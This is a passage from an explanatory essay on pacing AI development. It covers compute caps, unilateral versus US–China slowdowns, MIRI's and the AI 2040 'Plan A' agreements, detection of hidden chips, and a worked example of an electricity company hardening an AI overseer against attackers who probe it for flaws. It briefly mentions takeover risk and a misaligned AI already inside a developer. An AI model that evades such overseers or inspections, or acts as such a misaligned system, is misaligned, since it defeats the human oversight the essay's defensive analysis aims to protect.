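Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, offer one definition, in which companies would disclose how they use their compute, an independent auditor would check the figures, and a cap would limit the share that goes to making AI more capable. The rest could serve customers or support safety research. They estimate that a 15 per cent cap from January 2027 would delay runaway AI progress by about a year. They think this is probably too little to prevent a takeover, and would use the year to negotiate something stronger.

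#### Can one country slow down first?

An American slowdown would give up less of the country's lead if that lead comes mainly from chips. Parrack (2026) argues in *Can the US slow AI R&D and keep its lead over China?* that the United States is only a few months ahead of China in research but has about nine times as much AI compute. By the catch-up formula, a ninefold advantage is worth about 11 months if methods improve tenfold a year, and two years if they improve threefold. The United States could keep this advantage while limiting research if it keeps its chips and is willing to speed up again.

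*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) adds that an American slowdown would also slow China, because Chinese companies would have weaker models to distil and less to steal. The roadmap similarly argues that if a follower advances mainly by copying the leader, the leader gives up very little by pausing early.

This argument is strongest after the rival has caught up. If Norwood pauses today, the rival can still distil the models Norwood has already released, so in the first few months Norwood might lose almost as much of its lead as it would against an independent rival. Once the rival has caught up, it has nothing better to copy, so Norwood would have to tolerate a tie to benefit from the rival's dependence.

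The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which believes that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would probably kill everyone, is less optimistic about acting alone. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues) estimates that an American pause would last about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. A joint pause by the United States and China, without enforcement elsewhere, might last a couple of years.

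#### Two proposed agreements

MIRI's proposal would postpone superintelligence (AI much smarter than people at every mental task), potentially for decades. The United States and China would lead a coalition that bans any training run of more than 10^24 calculations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring. The ban would cover new models at the scale of DeepSeek's R1, which took about 4 × 10^24 calculations to train. People could keep using existing models.

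The coalition would enforce the limit by locating existing AI chips, tracking new ones and inspecting their use. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site. The coalition would also restrict research into more efficient methods. Without that restriction, if methods became ten times more efficient each year, a model that today takes 100 times the permitted computing power would fit under the limit in two years.

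Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their proposed agreement would mean giving up America's technological lead and useful AI. They also accept that governments don't yet have the political will for it.

*AI 2040*, published in July by Daniel Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project, describes a more permissive agreement, also called Plan A. The United States and China would audit each other's data centres and jointly raise a shared limit on AI capability. In the mid-2030s they would stop at roughly the level of top human experts and spend about ten years using AI systems at that level to solve alignment. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that companies would have to be open about "everything but the model weights".

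This plan gives China a reason to join, because an enforced tie is better for it than losing. The same tie gives Americans a reason to resist. Openness about methods could also leave dozens of developers close to the front if the agreement collapses, and no careful leader would then have months to spare. To deter violations, the plan would put each side's newest computers where the other side can reach them, so that a country that breaks the agreement may lose the hardware it needs to benefit from doing so.

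#### What an agreement does to the required lead

Without an agreement, the electricity company's available lead has to exceed the time it takes to replace the overseer. A ceiling on AI capability changes this requirement because the attackers' models stop improving when they reach it. Norwood's rivals also keep improving until they reach the ceiling, so their six-month lag behind Norwood disappears after about six months.

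If the overseer can withstand attackers who use models at the agreed capability ceiling, the company no longer needs a capability lead over them. But the agreement may not help the company at all if a model below the ceiling can find a flaw in the overseer, and people would keep inventing new attacks with the models they have. If the ceiling rises on a published schedule, the company also knows in advance when its attackers will get better models.

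The countries in the agreement still need a lead of their own over anyone who cheats. Let B be the time a cheat needs to build a forbidden system in secret, and D the time others need to detect the project and stop it. The agreement is safe enough if

P(B > D) ≥ 1 − a

where a is the accepted risk. This is the same comparison as before, with a cheat in place of the attacker and inspectors in place of the repair team.

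Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, by a contributor to the plan, reports an estimate that inspectors could find 98.5 per cent of existing chips. Suppose a country hides the other 1.5 per cent of its chips, and would need its whole original stock to build the forbidden system with today's methods. The hidden chips would be enough once better methods cut the compute needed 67-fold, which takes 22 months if methods improve tenfold a year and 46 months if they improve threefold. If the median time is 22 months and the relative spread is the same as in the electricity company's forecast, inspectors have about nine months to detect and stop the project to keep the risk that it succeeds first at 5 per cent.

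Kokotajlo's group calculates that the hidden project would need more than ten years. In this simplified version, it would take that long if the methods available to the cheat improved by only about 50 per cent a year. The group's own calculation is more detailed, but the comparison shows how much the delay depends on slowing research as well as finding chips.

One critic of *AI 2040* expected researchers to find a far more efficient way to train AI, perhaps one that works on modest hardware, and wanted to restrict what they may publish or tell one another. A defender replied that about 90 per cent of progress in methods helps only at large scale. Members of the group said the plan already slows this progress, and worried that stricter secrecy would make it harder for the public to judge the risks. Another weakness of secrecy is that the two governments would share an efficient method that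 each could run without the other knowing.

Even an honest agreement may not last. Astral Codex Ten notes that American and Russian limits on nuclear arms lasted decades before expiring in 2026, while the nuclear deal with Iran barely survived two years. The plan therefore aims to finish its safety work within a decade or two. An agreement that collapsed after two years would still give Norwood four times the six months it has now, as long as it used the time for safety work.

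### Needing less of a lead

The electricity company can't negotiate with China or control chip exports, but it can repair its own systems faster. In the earlier example it needed four months to replace the overseer and expected its lead to last six. Suppose now that its uncertainty is fixed in months, and that the available lead follows an ordinary bell curve with a standard deviation of 2.7 months. The risk then depends only on the difference between the two times:

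z = (expected lead − repair time) / 2.7

Here z is the number of standard deviations between the repair time and the expected lead.

| Change | Expected lead | Repair time | z | Risk of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 months | 4 months | 0.74 | 23% |
| Two more months of lead | 8 months | 4 months | 1.48 | 7% |
| Repair two months faster | 6 months | 2 months | 1.48 | 7% |

Speeding up repair by two months reduces the risk exactly as much as adding two months of lead, unless the uncertainty grows in proportion to the lead, as the company originally assumed. In that case, faster repair reduces the risk to 2 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for the longer lead.

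The company can realistically save six weeks by starting work on a replacement now and automating deployment. That brings the repair time down to two and a half months, which puts the risk at about 5 per cent if its original forecast is right. The remaining time goes into finding and testing a fix. Cutting the tests would be a poor way to save more time, since a bad overseer could cause the blackout it was supposed to prevent.

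Limiting access can also add time. Suppose an attacker needs 100,000 trial changes on average to find the overseer's flaw, and Norwood lets outsiders submit 1,000 a day to an online demonstration. The search takes about 100 days. A limit of 100 a day extends it to 1,000 days for the same attacker. If a better model then cuts the number of trials tenfold, the search takes 100 days again. The limit is useless against someone who has stolen a copy of the overseer, and weak against someone who opens many accounts or trains a good substitute for it.

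Other measures make a successful attack less harmful. The company could practise restoring power by hand and stop any single change from affecting more than one substation. If this cut the damage from an attack by three quarters, the company could accept a 20 per cent risk of a successful attack instead of 5 per cent, with the same expected damage. The median lead it needs would then fall from 9.7 months to 6.3, even if repair still took four months.

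This trade makes sense for a short blackout, but it would be reckless for a harm that nobody can undo. It also requires real preparation. A hospital that last tested its generators in 2019 hasn't reduced the damage by much.

Governments can also use the time from Toner's adaptation buffer for wider social preparation. In July 2026, Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, proposed an industry-funded body, under federal oversight, to test models before release. Axios reports that its reviews would be voluntary at first and could later become binding. With tests before release, infrastructure operators would learn of a new ability earlier and could start repairs sooner.

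Preparation helps most when people remain in charge for years. In the roadmap for Plan C, hardening society against AI attacks gets less attention than under Plans A or B, because the company will soon hand over to AI systems more capable than people. Some designs reduce the need for a lead, for example by rejecting doubtful inputs or limiting what each part of a system can do. None of these measures stops a misaligned AI already inside the company, although limiting its permissions may contain some of the damage.

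### Comparing the responses for a leader six months ahead

The table compares what each response offers Norwood and its customer. It assumes the six-month lag is also the electricity company's best guess for its available lead.

| Response | Likely result | Who has to act | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lengthen the lead | 12 months over China by 2028, perhaps 24 | The US government and its allies | American rivals, strong open models from other countries, theft and sabotage |
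| Spend the lead | One pause of about five months | Norwood's leaders | Safety problems that take years, and attackers who tamper with the AI during the pause |
| Slow everyone | No lag after about six months, but a ceiling on attackers' models | The United States and China at least | Flaws that models below the ceiling can find, hidden chips and efficient new methods |
| Need less of a lead | A risk of about 5 per cent for one replacement of the overseer | Norwood and the electricity company | Flaws that survive retraining, harms that nobody can undo, misaligned AI |

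The responses partly conflict. Each month that Norwood pauses shortens its lead over its rivals by a month, and an agreement between equals gives up the lead that export controls were supposed to create. But a lead may help secure an agreement. Anthropic expects China to cooperate more readily on safety when America is well ahead, and Kokotajlo's group expects China to accept a tie because it is behind. If both are right, America's bargaining position weakens as China catches up.

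Norwood and the electricity company should start with faster repair, because it doesn't conflict with the other measures and they need nobody's permission to do it. It is worth doing even if the lead turns out to be longer than expected. Norwood should also decide now what would trigger a pause and how long it would last, because its leaders will find it harder to agree on this when a rival is one month behind.

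Governments have to start earlier still, before the leading developer asks for a slowdown. Astral Codex Ten estimates that the technology governments need to monitor each other's data centres would take one to two years to get ready. If they wait for the developer's request, a six-month lead will run out before inspectors can do their work.
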